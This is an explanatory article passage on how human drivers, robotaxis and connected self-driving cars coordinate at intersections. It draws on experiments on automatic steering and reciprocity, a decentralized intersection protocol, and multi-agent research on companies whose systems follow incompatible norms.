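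The researchers also classified drivers by social value orientation. The share of purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% in manual cars to 79.3% with automatic steering. But the calculation does not credit drivers when the car swerves for them, so part of this increase reflects only their use of the system.

With automatic steering, drivers lost reciprocity but arrived 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned 12.5 cents more per round than in manual cars. They also earned more than the pairs who successfully took turns. Having the partner give way made drivers more satisfied with their partners, but earning more did not.

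In a further test, 15 pairs got automatic steering after the fifth round and soon gave way less. Another 15 pairs lost it after the fifth round and didn't start giving way significantly more often. Shirado and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect persists. But these pairs had never developed a habit of giving way together, and five rounds is a short time to develop one.

Taking turns has to work differently at a public crossing, because two drivers may never meet again. A driver can't return the favor to the stranger who gave way, but can give way to someone else later. The researchers mention this indirect reciprocity and give the Pittsburgh left as an example of a local norm, but they didn't test it.

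### Drivers who expect a robotaxi to stop

A robotaxi that reliably brakes can affect a human driver much as automatic steering affected the drivers in the experiment, because it makes going ahead safer. In the two-car game, a driver should go only if the chance that the other car will wait is above about 98%. If the other car is a robotaxi that always brakes in time, each side loses 1 point in a clash instead of 100. When the robotaxi waits with probability *q*, going is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*) points on average and waiting is worth 1 − *q*, so going is the better choice once *q* is above 50%.

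This weakens Google's remedy of inching forward, which works because other drivers fear a crash. A driver who trusts the robotaxi to brake will keep going first until the robotaxi takes its turn at least half the time.

The evidence that people do this is anecdotal. Google's Nathaniel Fairfield and Waymo's Chris Ludwick both described it, but neither gave a count, and both worked for a company that was defending pushier cars. The experiment by Shirado and colleagues didn't test this, because people drove both cars.

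Researchers could measure the effect by filming a four-way stop and comparing how often drivers go out of turn in front of robotaxis and in front of human-driven cars. They would have to compare cars that took equally long to set off. Otherwise they might conclude that drivers went first because they trusted the robotaxi to brake, when those drivers were just impatient with a slow car.

If the effect is real, recordings of people driving among other people are a poor guide to how they will treat a robotaxi. Recordings made by the robotaxis themselves would capture the difference, but they could go out of date with each software update. A driver who has learned to cut in front of Waymos may be surprised when an update makes them more assertive.

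### A convention for machines

Self-driving cars could instead have a convention of their own. Human priority rules have to suit people who can't see one another's routes and who need time to judge a gap. Cars that exchange their routes and positions by radio don't have these limits, so they could pass through an intersection without stopping, settle ties that the right-hand rule leaves open, and avoid much of the creeping and hesitation. Shirado and colleagues note that when every car is automated and connected, a central system can direct them all.

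*Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (Varma, Quan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that doesn't need a central controller. Each car broadcasts its route, position and speed, so the others can work out whether their paths cross its path or lead into the same exit lane. Within 15 metres of the centre of the crossing, each car has an "opinion" between 0 (yield) and 1 (go), which slows or speeds up its approach. The opinion moves towards 0 when another car on a conflicting path commits to going, and towards 1 when that car commits to yielding.

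The opinion is not the final decision. Five metres from the centre, the car broadcasts its arrival time, which sets the default order, and calculates when it would occupy the crossing at the highest speed allowed for its manoeuvre. It then compares this period with those of cars that have already committed to going. If its path crosses theirs, it goes only if the periods overlap by less than 0.6 seconds. Otherwise it yields until the other car has left.

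For example, a car going straight at up to 11.1 metres per second would occupy the crossing from about 0.5 to 1.8 seconds after reaching the five-metre mark. A car turning left at up to 8 metres per second would occupy it from about 0.6 to 2.4 seconds after its own arrival. If the turning car arrives one second after the first car, the periods overlap by 0.13 seconds and it can go. If it arrives half a second after the first car, they overlap by 0.63 seconds and it has to yield.

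The researchers simulated four connected cars with all 81 combinations of turns and reported three scenarios in detail. The table compares the time when the last car left the crossing with the time under a strict first-come, first-served order.

| Scenario | First come, first served | Proposed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| All four turn left | 22.20 s | 22.25 s |
| Mixed turns | 17.09 s | 17.20 s |
| Mixed turns, one car starting 1 metre closer | 17.09 s | 12.50 s |

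The scheme cut the time by 27% in the last scenario but was marginally slower in the other two, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement in all the non-trivial cases. The comparison was with other connected cars following a simple rule, so it doesn't show that the scheme moves traffic better than human drivers do. The scheme keeps the human convention of arrival order as its default.

### Traffic that can't join in

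The greatest difficulty is mixed traffic, which Varma and colleagues leave to future work. A human-driven car doesn't broadcast its route, and its driver can't receive the other cars' commitments. If half of all cars are connected and they arrive at random, four cars at a crossing are all connected only about 6% of the time, rising to about 66% when 90% of cars are connected. Until nearly every car is connected, each connected car still needs the human convention and has to know when to switch between following it and coordinating by broadcast.

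Switching could confuse people. Suppose two connected cars cross in an order they agreed on by radio while a human driver waits on a third approach. The driver sees one car go out of turn and can't tell whether the next will do the same. Drivers who often see this might stop respecting the order of arrival themselves.

Pedestrians can't take part in the protocol either, and the simulation doesn't include any. They get a chance to cross when a car stops at a line, but not when cars flow steadily through gaps of a second or less. The protocol would therefore have to reserve time for pedestrians without receiving a request from them.

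### Companies that want different rules

Companies would also have to agree on the protocol. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies what happens when separately trained systems all benefit from cooperating but their makers prefer different ways of doing it. Its experiments use abstract games rather than cars.

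In their main game, one player scores 4 and the other 1 if both choose the first option, each scores 2 if both choose the second, and neither scores if they choose differently. For robotaxis, the first option might be "cars with passengers go first", which favours a company whose cars are usually full, and the second "first come, first served". Reasonable standards of fairness favour different options. The first gives a higher total, 5 rather than 4, while the second gives more to whoever scores less. Alternating between them gives average scores of 3 and 1.5, which is best by another common standard, the product of the two scores.

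The researchers trained programs to play this game repeatedly. Each program aimed for either the highest total score or equal scores, and punished a partner that departed from its aim. Separately trained programs with the same aim cooperated well. Pairs aiming for the highest total scored 3.87 and 0.97, and pairs aiming for equal scores got 2 each. When the two programs had different aims, both scored zero, because each treated the other's cooperative moves as cheating and punished them.

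A second training method gave the programs no fixed standard, but separate training runs still settled on different outcomes. The programs averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their own training partners, but only 1.30 and 0.70 with partners from other runs. Two companies could therefore build incompatible systems without choosing different principles.

One remedy is for each system to broadcast a list of the standards it accepts. If the lists overlap, the systems pick one of the shared standards at random. Otherwise, each uses its own default. The table shows the two players' scores.

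| | Player 2 accepts highest total | Player 2 accepts equal scores | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts equal scores** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both are flexible, player 1 can raise its score from 3 to 4 by insisting on the highest total, and player 2 can raise its score from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing. This is like the two-car game, except that companies are competing over whose rule will apply instead of who goes first. A later paper on the same problem, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), introduces "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different norms depending on the circumstances. A flexible policy still has to avoid being exploited by one that follows only its preferred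 norm.

The problem disappears when both options are equally good for both players. Stastny and colleagues show that in such a game, accepting either option is always the best choice. Robotaxi companies may be nearly indifferent between rules for ending a standoff, because each company's cars would sometimes gain from a rule and sometimes lose. They are less likely to agree on a rule that regularly favours full cars or large fleets.

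Stastny and colleagues assume that the makers release their systems without consulting one another. But three companies operating in the same city can talk, and a regulator can choose a rule if they don't agree. The rule could cover only standoffs. On a narrow street, for instance, the car with the nearer gap behind it could reverse. Human drivers could follow this rule without a radio, although two cars at nearly equal distances would still need a tie-break.
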